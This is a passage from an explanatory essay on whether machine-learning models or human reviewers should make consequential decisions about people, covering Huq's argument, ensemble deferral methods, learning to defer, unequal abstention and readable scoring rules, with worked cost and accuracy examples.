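The same consistency can be a fault. In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) compared three models with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. The models varied far less than the people. But they largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and ignored the law when told to do justice, whereas people balanced the two. Developers have since replaced these models, which included GPT-4o, and newer ones may be less rigid.

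*InsClaimBench*, published in October 2026, tested six models on insurance claims. They made the right decision on whether to pay in 74% to 80% of cases, and got both the decision and the amount right in 48% to 73%. Results depended heavily on the type of claim. Kimi-K2.6, for example, was right about payment in 87% of car claims but only 70% of medical ones. An insurer would need to know how often its own staff are right about the same claims before it could call these figures good or bad.

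Hospital studies often treat the professionals' decisions as the correct answers. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* compared seven models from 2025 with the urgency ratings that 25 physicians had given 39,375 patients at a Greek hospital. The best two matched the physicians 61.7% of the time. Because the study counted every disagreement as the model's error, no model could have outperformed the physicians. *Artificial intelligence vs. emergency physicians* instead scored both the physicians and the models on diagnosis. The physicians were right in 92% of cases and three older ChatGPT models in 97% to 99%, though the researchers found no clear evidence that the models were better.

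Close cases seem to be hard for language models too. In *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage*, Narang, Addo and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5-mini pairs of clinical notes, drawn from 228,104 children's visits, and asked which child was more seriously ill. The model was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and it did better when the children differed more in how ill they were.

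Agreement among language models is weak evidence that they are right. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) used three models and three people to grade AI-written analyses of human rights cases. The models agreed with one another far more than the people did, but their grades followed a different pattern from the people's. An organisation that replaced inconsistent staff with such models would get consistent decisions, but would still have to check whether those decisions were good.

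### Huq's right to a well-calibrated machine decision

The legal scholar Aziz Huq gives the fullest argument that the people subject to a decision may themselves be better off with a machine. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) examines decisions in which the state gives someone a benefit or imposes a burden, such as welfare or bail. People design every model and choose its data, so a right to some human involvement would always be satisfied. Huq argues that a meaningful right must therefore require human judgement after the machine has classified the person. He then considers four possible reasons for granting such a right.

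One reason to leave the decision to the model is accuracy. US courts promise people a process that keeps errors acceptably low across all cases, not a correct decision in each one. Huq thinks that where people and machines can do the same task, the machine will often make fewer errors, so accuracy may favour the machine. He gives the example of Flint, Michigan, which had an effective model for finding defective water pipes. Under pressure from residents, the city went back to human judgement in 2018 and found far fewer defective pipes.

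Another reason people want human review is to take part in the decision and give reasons. Huq accepts that being shut out of a decision can be distressing, but he doubts that taking part has enough value, apart from any effect on the result, to support a general right. He uses existing law as a rough guide to how much weight participation deserves.

People also object that a machine judges them by statistics about others. Huq compares this to guessing from another room that his laptop screen is blue, because it is blue nine-tenths of the time. A friend who walks past can see that it is blue. Both have grounds for the belief, but only the friend's evidence depends on what the screen shows at that moment. Huq grants that this difference matters for punishment, because a penalty deters people only if it depends on what they did. But deterrence is the state's interest more than the individual's,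 and most official uses of machine learning predict behaviour instead of establishing what happened.

The last candidate is the effect on society. Automation makes state power easier to use and may give more of it to organisations that are already powerful. Huq shares this worry but doubts that scattered individuals could correct the imbalance by each demanding a human decision. He prefers system-wide remedies, such as frequent audits.

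Huq therefore tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. In statistics, a model is well calibrated if its predicted risks match actual rates, so that, for example, 10% of the people it gives a 10% risk turn out to have the outcome. Huq uses the term more broadly to mean that the model must not rely on flawed data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and should respect due process, privacy and equality. He excludes decisions that have too little data, have no measurable outcome, or depend on ethical judgement. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) sums up the proposal as a right to better decisions, whether people or machines make them.

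A year later, in Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong?*, Huq added that appeals to a person can increase the total number of errors. He imagines wealthy parents contesting low grades that their children deserved. Suppose a model gives 50 of 1,000 students the wrong grade, and 100 students appeal, 20 of whom did get the wrong grade. Reviewers correct 15 of those 20 grades but also raise 25 that were right, so the number of wrong grades rises from 50 to 60. The 30 wronged students who did not appeal keep their wrong grades, whereas repairing the model could help all 50.

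The weakness of this approach is that repairs take time. Huq himself describes the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman whose application for housing assistance failed because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The error was found only because one conscientious official looked into it. An audit might have protected later applicants, but Taylor needed somebody to correct her own file. Huq's argument therefore supports testing models more strongly than it supports doing without appeals.

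### Biased records and evenly split models

Testing a model requires a record of what happened, and the record may be biased. *Racial Bias in Bail Decisions*, by Arnold, Dobbie and Yang, cites studies showing that US authorities are more likely to search, charge and convict black people than similar white people. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people each include 200 offenders, and police arrest half of the offenders in the first group and a quarter in the second. The record will show 100 arrests in the first group and 50 in the second. A model that predicts arrests correctly will rate the first group twice as risky, and it will appear accurate when tested against the same record. Missed court dates, which the New York study used, are less prone to this problem because they do not depend on whom the police search.

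Human judges read the same records and add biases of their own. In Arnold and colleagues' data, judges were 3.6 percentage points more likely to require money bail from black defendants than from white ones. Huq argues that returning decisions to people would keep the unfair pattern of errors and add more errors. If he is right, a biased record is a reason to distrust the model's measured accuracy, but not evidence that a person would do better.

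Average accuracy is also a poor defence of a decision on which equally good models disagree. Suppose two models each classify 90 of 100 applicants correctly and disagree on 10. Each is right on five of the disputed applicants and 85 of the other 90, so its accuracy is 50% for the disputed group and about 94% for the rest. The lender can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but the model's success with other applicants does not help those in the disputed group. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) argues that a rule's treatment of a person should take account of how uncertain its prediction is and how much harm a mistake would do, as well as how far it considers the individual.

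Treating like cases alike doesn't resolve this applicant's complaint either. The model would give everyone with her record the same decision, but another equally accurate model would give them all the opposite one. In *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, Solove and Matsumi (2023) object more generally to using people's flaws to argue for machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations.

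Defenders of the model can reply that the evidence doesn't show that people do better on the disputed cases. Meehl's successors and the bail researchers measured performance across many cases, and a loan officer, like the model, may be right only half the time about the disputed ones. If so, sending her the file costs money without improving accuracy. But then the lender can defend the model's decision only as cheap and quick, not as probably correct.

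Posner, whose experiments found AI models more consistent than judges, would still have a person decide the closest cases. The University of Chicago Law School quotes him as wanting "a human to flip the coin so we can argue about it". He did not claim that the human would be right more often. An organisation that accepts his view could still leave every other case to the model, provided it can tell which cases are close.

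## The case for deferring only the uncertain cases

An organisation can let an ensemble of models decide most cases and send a person only those on which the models are divided. This is close to what most respondents to Meyer and colleagues' survey wanted, and it saves reviewers' time, which costs more than computing time. On the datasets researchers commonly use, Cooper and colleagues could train and combine all their models in under an hour of computing.

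### When deferral pays

Deferral makes sense when the mistakes it prevents cost more than the review. Let m be the probability that the model is wrong about a case and h the probability that the reviewer would be wrong. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision and c the cost of a review. If the model decides, the expected cost is m × L. If a person decides, it is c + h × L, because the organisation pays for the review and still bears the cost of the reviewer's mistakes. Deferral is cheaper when

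m × L > c + h × L,

which is the same as m − h > c / L.

Suppose a wrong decision costs a lender $200, and a review takes 20 minutes of an employee's time at $40 an hour, or $13.33. If the model has a 40% chance of being wrong about an application, keeping its decision costs $80 on average. If the reviewer errs on 15% of such applications, deferral costs $13.33 + $30 = $43.33, which is less. If she errs on 35%, deferral costs $13.33 + $70 = $83.33, so keeping the model's decision is cheaper even though the reviewer is more accurate. A review pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of error by more than 13.33 / 200, or about 6.7 percentage points.

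By the same arithmetic, many decisions aren't worth reviewing. If the model's chance of error is below 6.7%, even a reviewer who never makes mistakes costs more than she saves. A model for a yes-or-no decision shouldn't be wrong more than half the time, since the lender could then reverse its answers. Review therefore can't save money when it costs more than half as much as an error. At $13.33 a review, that excludes any decision where a mistake costs less than about $27.

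The answer also depends on whose losses the lender counts. Suppose a wrong decision costs the applicant a further $1,000. If the lender counts that loss too, L is $1,200. The model's decision then costs $480 on average and the less accurate reviewer's costs $433.33, so the review the lender would have refused to pay for is now worthwhile.

Both probabilities have to describe the case at hand, because models and reviewers can each do much worse on disputed files than on routine ones. Nobody can observe the chance of error for a single applicant, so developers estimate it roughly from how much the models disagree. Developers differ on how many models must agree before a case is decided automatically.

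### Selective ensembles

*Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) uses a statistical test to decide when an ensemble should abstain. The developer trains n models that differ only in something arbitrary, such as the random seed, and counts their votes on each applicant. She then runs a binomial test, which gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if every model had tossed a fair coin. If that probability is 5% or less, the ensemble returns the majority's prediction. Otherwise it abstains.

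With five models, the ensemble always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance with a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%. With ten models, it makes a prediction only if the vote is at least 9–1. A split at least that uneven has a 2.1% probability, compared with 10.9% for 8–2. With twenty models, the vote must be at least 15–5.

The true majority is the prediction that most models would make for an applicant if the developer could train an endless supply of them in the same way. Black and colleagues prove that, with this test, the ensemble has at most a 5% chance of returning the opposite prediction for any applicant. Two lenders that each trained their own ensemble this way would therefore seldom give the same person opposite answers.

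To see how often the ensembles abstain in practice, Black and her co-authors trained hundreds of models on each of seven datasets. Five of the datasets consist of ordinary records. Two are on credit, two are on medicine, and the fifth is Adult, a set of US census records used to predict whether somebody earns more than $50,000.

| Dataset | Cases on which at least two of 24 single models disagreed | Abstention rate with 10 models | Abstention rate with 20 models |
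|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 57.0% | 29.1% | 16.5% |
| Warfarin dosing | 9.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Adult | 8.7% | 4.3% | 2.4% |
| Taiwanese Credit | 8.2% | 3.9% | 2.3% |
| Seizure | 6.0% | 2.6% | 1.4% |

On the other two datasets, which consist of images, ensembles of 20 models abstained on 3.6% and 1.9% of cases. German Credit is the exception, probably because it has a sample of only 800. In all seven datasets, no two selective ensembles of ten or more models gave opposite predictions about the same case.

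The selective ensemble abstains on cases that the models predict badly. On German Credit, a majority vote of 20 models was right about 74.7% of cases, while the selective ensemble correctly predicted 66.4%. The 8.3-point difference comes from the 16.5% of cases on which the ensemble abstained, so the majority vote would have been right about roughly half of them. The same subtraction gives between 50% and 60% for the other four datasets in the table. At a 50% chance of error, the lender in the example would lose $100 per case on average by keeping the model's decision, and review would save money as long as the reviewer erred on fewer than about 43% of these cases.

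Abstention rates this low partly reflect how little the models differed. When Black and her co-authors kept the seed fixed and left one record out of the training data each time, abstention on German Credit with 20 models fell to 7.9%. So a developer can get almost any rate by choosing what to vary. The training data and the learning procedure also matter, according to *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026), but covering these sources of variation does not necessarily take many models. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026), small sets of models that varied in all the important ways closely reproduced the amount of ambiguity in a set of about two million.

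### Deferral by self-consistency

Cooper and colleagues set a minimum level of agreement instead. They calculate every person's self-consistency from 101 models. If the self-consistency reaches a chosen level, the ensemble returns the majority's prediction. Otherwise, the ensemble abstains. Their experiments use a level of 0.75, which requires at least 87 of the 101 models to agree.

They tested the method on the same census records, which they call Old Adult to distinguish them from a newer version. Single models were wrong about 17% of people. The ensemble was wrong about 8% of the people for whom it made a prediction, while the error rate among those on whom it abstained was close to 40%. So the models were often wrong about people with low self-consistency. But the ensemble abstained on 28.4% of men and 11.2% of women, which would leave reviewers with a lot of files to read.

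Cooper and her co-authors also tried a two-stage version that abstains less, in which each of the 101 voters is a majority vote of 51 models. Suppose 60% of single models would approve an applicant. The probability that two of them agree is 0.6² + 0.4², or 0.52, so the simple method abstains. If the 51 models in each group were independent, about 93% of the groups would have a majority for approval. Two groups would then agree with a probability of about 0.87, and the ensemble would approve the applicant. In practice, the models in a group share a resampled dataset, so the effect is weaker, but it still reduces abstentions.

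On Old Adult, the second stage cut abstention to 5.4% of men and 2.0% of women, but the error rate among decided cases rose from 8% to 14%. Out of 1,000 men, the simple version decides 716 and gets about 77 wrong, while the two-stage version decides 946 and gets about 164 wrong. If both make roughly the same mistakes on the 716, the second stage adds 230 decisions and gets about 87 of them, or 38%, wrong. The trade-off was similar for decision trees trained on COMPAS, where abstention fell from about 63% to between 12% and 15%, and the error rate rose from 22–24% to 32–33%.

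The value of the second stage depends on how accurate the reviewers are. When the model has a 38% chance of error, accepting its decision costs the lender an expected $76. Sending the case to a reviewer would cost an expected $43.33 if the reviewer errs on 15% of these files, but $83.33 if the reviewer errs on 35%. A lender with good reviewers would therefore lose money if it adopted the two-stage version just to defer fewer cases.

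### Significant majorities and wide majorities

The binomial test and the self-consistency threshold can give opposite results for the same vote.

| Vote | Binomial test at the 5% level | Self-consistency | Threshold of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | Abstain | 1.00 | Predict |
| 9–1 | Predict | 0.80 | Predict |
| 15–5 | Predict | 0.61 | Abstain |
| 61–40 | Predict | 0.52 | Abstain |
| 532–468 | Predict | 0.50 | Abstain |

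A 15–5 vote among twenty models passes the binomial test, but two of those models picked at random would agree only 61% of the time. To meet a threshold of 0.75 for this pairwise agreement, the vote would have to be at least 18–2.

The gap widens as the number of models grows. An opinion poll of 1,000 voters can show fairly reliably that a candidate leads by 53% to 47%, and polling more people makes the lead more certain without making the electorate less divided. Similarly, training more models makes it easier to tell which prediction has the majority. A developer who uses the binomial test can therefore reduce abstentions by training more models, even though the models still disagree about the same applicants as much as before. Self-consistency doesn't have this problem, because extra models only make its estimate of agreement more precise.

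Cooper and colleagues object that selective ensembles can reliably identify the majority prediction even when that prediction is arbitrary. They also criticise ordinary majority voting, which would accept a 51–50 split that two more models might reverse. Black and colleagues say that preventing inconsistent predictions and abstaining from uncertain ones are different goals, and they do not claim to measure doubt about the right answer. Their test suits a lender that retrains its model every month and wants the same applicant to get the same answer each time. It is a poor way to choose who gets a human reviewer, because someone who would get a different decision from 468 out of 1,000 good models has a strong claim to one.

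The 0.75 threshold is also a choice, and Cooper and her co-authors say that the right level depends on the task. A lender can use the deferral rule to choose it. It first sorts past applications by self-consistency and measures how often the majority prediction was wrong at each level. It then has reviewers decide a sample of them without knowing the outcomes. With the costs in the example, the lender should defer at the levels where the reviewers' error rate is more than 6.7 percentage points below the model's. This works only for applications with a known outcome, which usually excludes the ones the lender refused.

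### Whether ensembles resolve disagreement or hide it

Voting improves some predictions because part of each model's error comes from quirks in its training records, and these errors partly cancel out when many models vote. But for a loan applicant denied by a 60–40 vote, the ensemble has only replaced an arbitrary choice of model with majority rule. If the lender reports only the decision, she can't find out that 40% of the models would have approved her.

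A better way to resolve a disagreement is to find out which model is wrong. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026) automates this, building on earlier theoretical work by Aaron Roth and colleagues. The procedure picks the two models that disagree most and collects the cases that one scores clearly higher than the other. It compares both models' scores with the known outcomes of those cases, which the developer has kept out of training. It then moves the less accurate model's scores towards the outcomes and the average of all the models, and keeps this correction only if it reduces the model's error. The procedure applies the correction to new cases where the same two models disagree in the same direction, and moves on to the next pair.

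In tests of this procedure with 25 models, the share of cases in which two models' scores differed by more than five percentage points fell by 99.7% on Adult and 99.8% on COMPAS. Accuracy was 0.3% higher on Adult and 0.7% lower on COMPAS than with simple averaging of the models. Unlike a vote, the procedure uses evidence about which model is wrong, so there is more reason to think it resolved the disagreement.

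But models can agree on a person's risk and still be unable to predict what she will do. Suppose one model gives a group of applicants a 30% risk of default and another gives them 55%. Similar borrowers defaulted 45% of the time, so the reconciliation procedure moves both models towards 45%. With a threshold of one half, both now predict repayment, which is wrong for 45% of the group. These applicants may still deserve a reviewer with better information, but a lender that defers only when models disagree would no longer send them to one. The lender should instead defer cases based on the estimated chance of error, or measure disagreement before reconciling the models.

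Reconciliation also leaves errors that all the models share. Haghighat and colleagues found that it shrank the average gap between the models' scores and the outcomes of the most similar past cases by only 5% on Adult and 2% on COMPAS. A separate correction, which adjusts each model where its scores are consistently too high or too low for similar people, reduced this gap more. They also tried changing the recorded outcomes of people whom the models confidently got wrong. This can fix mistakes in the data, but it can also overwrite the correct records of people who repaid against the odds, and it did not consistently reduce disagreement by itself.

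A system that sends people only the cases on which models disagree will miss the errors that all the models share. Banerjee, Marrinan and Sarwate (2026), in *Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability*, measure how many errors such a system misses. They score each case by how far the models' average prediction is from 0.5, minus how much the predictions change when the input changes slightly. If the average is 0.80 and small changes move the predictions by 0.10, the score is 0.30 − 0.10, or 0.20. Cases with low scores go to a person. The method can therefore catch a case that is close to the boundary even if all the models agree on it.

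In one test by Banerjee and colleagues, language models judged whether two sentences meant the same thing. When the system used a single model, about 40% of its errors never reached a reviewer. That share fell to about 25% with three models and 15% with the full set of 100, and most of the improvement came with the first ten models. The researchers assume that the reviewer is always right, so their results show how many errors reach a reviewer, not how many the reviewer corrects.

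### Learning to defer

All these methods use information only about the models. But a case that is hard for the models can be just as hard for the reviewer, and deferring it then adds work without improving the decision. Learning to defer takes account of both the models and the reviewers. The developer collects past cases with known outcomes, along with the model's prediction and each reviewer's decision, and uses them to train a router, an additional model that assigns each new case to the model or a reviewer.

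*Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule, which is to send each case to the model or reviewer with the lowest expected cost, counting both errors and fees. With one reviewer and a model that costs nothing to run, this is the deferral rule above. The router that assigns cases is trained on what each option would have cost in past cases, with more weight on the lower-cost options. Montreuil and colleagues prove that as the router approaches the best possible training result, the expected cost of its choices approaches the lowest possible.

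The benefit comes from differences between reviewers. One loan officer may be excellent with self-employed applicants but no better than the model with everyone else, so a good router sends her only the self-employed. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested this kind of matching on photographs that people had labelled. The researchers divided the human labels into three groups to represent three experts, then added errors so that each expert was reliable only on certain kinds of picture. They compared their router with a system that deferred whenever the model's confidence fell below 50% and chose among the available experts at random. The router picked substantially more accurate experts. Because the researchers created these differences between experts, the test shows that a router can find such differences, but not that real loan officers differ as much.

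Montreuil and her co-authors extend the approach to the information the reviewer sees. Before sending a case to a reviewer, the system also decides whether to buy an extra piece of information, which is worthwhile if it reduces the expected cost of errors by more than its price. Suppose a $10 employment check would lower the reviewer's error rate on the difficult applications from 35% to 20%. Deferral with the check would cost $13.33 + $10 + $40 = $63.33, compared with $80 for the model's decision, so a review that was not worth paying for becomes worthwhile. The extra information matters most when nobody can predict the outcome from the file alone.

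A router of this kind has to learn how well each reviewer does with each document, but past files rarely contain every document. Montreuil and colleagues address this by using a reference reviewer whose decision without extra information is on every record. Suppose another option is wrong 10% of the time when the reference is right and 60% when the reference is wrong, and the reference is wrong in about 20% of cases. The option's overall error rate is then 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 60% = 20%. On two benchmark tasks, one involving fact-checking, this method had the lowest average loss at every fee they tested when it could learn from complete records. When the budget for buying information was limited, learning from incomplete records usually worked better.

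A reviewer's accuracy on each kind of case may depend on the mix of cases they see, though most versions of learning to defer assume it is fixed. *Too Much of the Same* (2026) found that when training data contained many more cases of one outcome than the other, the imbalance changed the mix of cases that several deferral methods sent to people. In a user study, participants who received such an unbalanced mix were less accurate on whichever outcome was more common in it. They were more likely to switch wrongly to the other answer after a long run of identical answers, perhaps because the run made them suspicious, but the researchers call this explanation inconclusive. If it is right, a lender can't measure its reviewers' accuracy on a balanced sample and assume it will be the same on deferred cases. In the running example, an increase in the reviewer's error rate from 15% to 35% would turn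 a good deferral into a bad one.

The researchers suggest telling reviewers that their cases may be unbalanced, or building the effect into the router. Other recent work drops further assumptions. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) deals with experts who change over time, and *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) with experts who have a queue of cases. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (2026) warns that a system may also defer too little, keeping cases on which its model is unreliable. It advises organisations to test their chosen deferral rate before relying on it.

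### Unequal abstention

A system that defers uncertain cases may defer cases from some groups more often than others. In the census data, Cooper and colleagues' simple method abstained on men about two and a half times as often as on women. The two-stage version reduced the gap between the two rates from 17.2 percentage points to 3.4, but the ratio hardly changed.

Cooper and her co-authors think abstaining more often for one group than another may be reasonable, because the alternative is to give one group less accurate and more arbitrary predictions. Single models misclassified 21.2% of men and 9.0% of women. The simple ensemble misclassified 10.7% of the men and 4.2% of the women for whom it made a prediction, so the gap fell from 12.2 points to 6.5. They also found that large differences in abstention rates were uncommon. On COMPAS, for example, the same type of model abstained on 53.9%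 of non-white defendants and 53.6% of white ones.

*Knowing When to Defer* (2025) makes a similar argument about software that predicts whether pupils will answer mathematics questions correctly. The software abstained at nearly equal rates by gender (19–22%), but more often for older year groups (22–29%) than for younger ones (15–18%). The researchers don't consider this unfair, because older pupils get harder questions, which makes the predictions less certain.

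This defence works when the task is harder for one group, but a prediction can also be uncertain because the organisation has poor data. A lender with few past customers from a minority may find that its models disagree more often about those applicants. Deferring these cases is better than guessing, but the lender is responsible for the gap and can reduce it by collecting better records. An abstention rate alone doesn't show whether the uncertainty comes from the task or the data.

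The harm also depends on what happens to the deferred cases. If a skilled reviewer decides them promptly, the group with more deferrals gets more careful treatment. If the cases wait for weeks, or if the lender treats an abstention as a refusal, that group suffers most of the harm caused by deferral. An organisation should therefore compare waiting times and final error rates between groups, as well as abstention rates.

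Developers can build fairness into the router. In 2018, David Madras and colleagues added a penalty for differences between groups in false alarms and misses. *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) points out that this method needs to know each new person's group, which a hospital or lender may not have recorded. The paper also finds that the usual fairness tests for medical AI ignore deferral, so a model can pass them and still become unfair once some of its cases go to people. Deferral can also reveal personal information. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* gives the example of a loan system whose pattern of deferrals could disclose applicants' demographic characteristics, even if the lender never publishes them.

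## The case for published rules and favourable defaults

Deferral keeps the model and sends the cases it handles badly to a person. An institution can also replace an opaque model with a rule short enough for applicants to read, or announce in advance how it will settle doubtful cases, for instance in the applicant's favour or by lot. Neither method requires anyone to study each file, so both could suit an institution with far more doubtful cases than reviewers.

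### The argument against predictive optimisation

*Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023) is the broadest attack on opaque models. It defines "predictive optimisation" systems as those that use machine learning to predict a person's future and base a decision about that person on the prediction. The definition excludes software that applies a benefits agency's written eligibility rules. It also excludes software that learns to grade essays from past marks, because it doesn't predict a future event. Wang and colleagues searched 387 articles, reports and web pages, found 47 systems that fit the definition, and studied eight with serious consequences, including COMPAS and the hiring software HireVue.

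Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues raised seven objections to those claims and found at least partial evidence for each one in all eight systems they examined. Several objections concern accuracy. Records may count arrests instead of crimes, and a model's training data may come from a different population than the one it is used on. In some places that use the Public Safety Assessment, an American bail tool, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in the training data, so the tool's thresholds lead courts to jail too many people.

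Even a correct prediction may not show what to do. If a defendant is likely to miss court because he will forget the date, a reminder would help more than jail. Extra tutoring would be wasted on a student who is likely to drop out because she is moving to another city.

Claims that a model is fair have a mathematical limit, because definitions of fairness can conflict. If two groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect model whose scores are well calibrated for both can't also have the same false-alarm rate for both. The developer has to give up one of these, and Wang and colleagues found that developers rarely explain which definition they chose or why.

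The objection to the efficiency claim is the most relevant to human review. Any system makes mistakes, so people need an explanation of their result, access to the data about them, and somebody who can correct it. Providing all of this for a complex model is expensive, and an institution that does it properly loses much of the saving. None of the eight systems seemed to do enough of this. Wang and colleagues also describe a Dutch algorithm for detecting welfare fraud that wrongly accused 30,000 parents, who had no effective way to object. The prime minister and his cabinet eventually resigned.

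Wang and colleagues conclude that such systems are "illegitimate by default" and that developers should have to answer each objection before an institution uses one. They would require less of a travel agency that predicts who wants a holiday than of a state that decides about someone who can't go elsewhere.

Wang and colleagues' argument is less decisive when the alternative is an unaided official, because they accept that human judgement is also noisy, costly and biased. Somebody persuaded by the New York bail study might reasonably prefer a flawed model that jails fewer people. Wang and colleagues also allow that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative causes other serious harm. Their argument therefore depends a lot on whether a readable rule can do the same job as the model.

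### Scoring systems

A scoring system is a short rule that adds whole-number points for a few facts and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a lender publishes the one below and refuses anyone with 3 points or more.

| Fact about the applicant | Points |
|---|---|
| Missed a payment in the past year | 2 |
| Repayments would take more than 40% of income | 2 |
| Less than a year in the current job | 1 |
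| Savings worth at least three months' repayments | −1 |

An applicant who missed a payment and started her job six months ago has 3 points, so the lender refuses her. She can check the sum herself. If her bank recorded the missed payment by mistake, her correct total is 1, and she knows which entry to dispute. A reviewer then only has to check that one fact, which is much quicker than reconsidering the whole application. If the entry is right, she knows that saving three months' repayments would reduce her total to 2.

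The lender can write such a rule by hand or have a computer search for the points that best fit past loans. A computer-built rule that predicts default is still predictive optimisation by Wang and colleagues' definition, and most of their objections still apply. It mainly answers their objection about contesting decisions. Wang and colleagues point out that traditional credit scores have many faults even though people can interpret them.

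Wang and colleagues discuss critics of rules written by officials, who say that officials pick categories by intuition, seldom test whether they work, and sometimes add one because an interest group lobbied for it. The categories are also crude, since a household just above the poverty line counts the same as a rich one. Wang and colleagues reply that officials could test their rules, and that well-designed formulas people can work out by hand have matched machine learning on a range of tasks.

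Their best example is the distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States while supplies were short. The authorities used categories, with healthcare workers among the first and older people ahead of younger ones, although they could have used a model to rank everybody by risk of death. People could work out roughly when their turn would come, and could argue about the order. Healthcare workers went early partly because they had put themselves in danger for others, a reason that would not be reflected in a prediction of deaths.

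But a short rule is rigid. The lender's rule gives the same point to somebody who has just moved to a better job and somebody whose last employer dismissed him. Adding more facts would fix some of these cases but make the rule longer and harder to read. Letting staff make exceptions would bring back human review, along with its cost and inconsistency. The lender has to accept some plainly wrong results or keep an appeal process for unusual cases.

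People can also game a rule they have read, for example by borrowing savings from a relative for a week. Wang and colleagues note that people already open store cards to raise their credit scores, which doesn't make them more able to repay. They also describe a rejected American proposal to allocate kidneys by how long each patient was expected to live after a transplant. Patients whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have been more likely to get one, so the proposal would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys.

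Secrecy offers only limited protection against gaming. COMPAS asks defendants whether they agree that a hungry person has a right to steal, and they can guess the safer answer without seeing the formula. Publishing a rule gives everyone the same chance to adapt, instead of favouring people with good advice. The lender can limit the harm from gaming by using facts that it can verify and that matter in themselves. An applicant who pays every bill on time for a year just to avoid 2 points has probably become a better borrower.

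### Why simple rules can match complex models

Choosing a readable rule often means giving up little accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a study in which a formula with two facts about each defendant predicted reoffending nearly as well as COMPAS, which had 137. The credit-scoring company FICO found that complex models did only slightly better than simpler ones, and chose the simpler ones because people could interpret them.

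In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why this happens. They use "noise" to mean anything, such as whether a released prisoner will find a job, that makes an outcome hard to predict from the records. Suppose one model is wrong about 10% of people and another about 15%, and chance then reverses one outcome in five. The first model is then wrong in 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26% of cases, and the second in 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 85% = 29%. The gap shrinks from five percentage points to three, so more models fall within a given margin of the best.

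Noise also makes each error rate harder to measure. If each result counts as 1 for an error and 0 otherwise, a model with an error rate of e has a variance of e(1 − e) per result. For the first model, noise raises this variance from 0.09 to about 0.19. In a test on 500 people, the typical error in measuring the model's error rate would grow from 1.3 percentage points to 2.

Semenova and colleagues trace four steps from noise to simple rules:

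1. Noise increases the variance of the models' errors.
2. With higher variance, a model's results on its training records become a worse guide to its results on new people. A complex model suffers most, because it has more freedom to learn accidents in the records.
3. An analyst who tests models on records kept out of training notices the problem and switches to a simpler type of model.
4. Among simpler models, a larger fraction come close to the best, so there is a good chance that one of them is simpler still.

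They prove the first step for several kinds of noise and support the second with a mathematical bound. For the third, they added noise to four datasets and fitted decision trees, which classify people through a series of yes-or-no questions. The more noise they added, the fewer levels of questions the best tree had. They confirmed the fourth step on 19 datasets.

They also found that noise tends to make the good models disagree more. So when many predictions are ambiguous, a simple rule often sacrifices little accuracy. This is the best technical argument for published rules. An institution whose models disagree about a large share of applicants probably has less accuracy to lose by giving up the complex ones.

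The argument implies that a good simple rule probably exists, but does not guarantee it. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) notes that it is easy to construct data with very few good models. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) adds that simple formulas must be able to approximate the complex ones well enough. The evidence also comes mainly from tables of recorded facts, such as a lender's or a court's, and a hospital could not find tumours on a scan with a rule that awards points for a few pixels.

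### Scoring systems for Catalan prisons

*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, by Ashwin Singh and Carlos Castillo, tests readable rules against RisCanvi, a tool that prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009 to estimate the risk that an inmate will reoffend. RisCanvi combines 43 facts, 20 that can't change, such as age at the first offence, and 23 that can, such as education. Staff consider the resulting risk level in assessments that courts use when deciding on parole.

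Reoffending here means going back to prison to serve a sentence for a crime committed within five years of release. Working out who has reoffended is slow because some people return to prison for crimes they committed before their first sentence. Singh and Castillo turned the legal rules into a program and checked its results against official labels for releases from 2010 to 2015. The resulting dataset covers 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's current training data.

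They then had a computer search for scoring systems in which a bad sign could never lower a score and progress in rehabilitation could never raise it. They compared these systems with RisCanvi and with CatBoost, a complex model that combines many decision trees and that an outside audit had recommended as RisCanvi's replacement. They tested them all on 1,881 releases from 2019, of which 29% led to reoffending. The last row of the table shows a policy that combines many scoring systems.

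| System | False positives | False negatives | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 5.2% | 84.3% | 55.3% |
| CatBoost | 46.6% | 12.1% | 70.7% |
| Single scoring system | 43.0% | 17.0% | 70.0% |
| Lowest-risk policy | 27.8% | 31.1% | 70.6% |

The false positive rate is the share of people who did not reoffend but whom the system classed as reoffenders. The false negative rate is the share of reoffenders it missed. Balanced accuracy is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders that the system classified correctly. RisCanvi had a low false positive rate only because it seldom predicted reoffending. The single scoring system nearly matched CatBoost, a model that nobody can read, so the prisons would gain almost no accuracy by choosing CatBoost.

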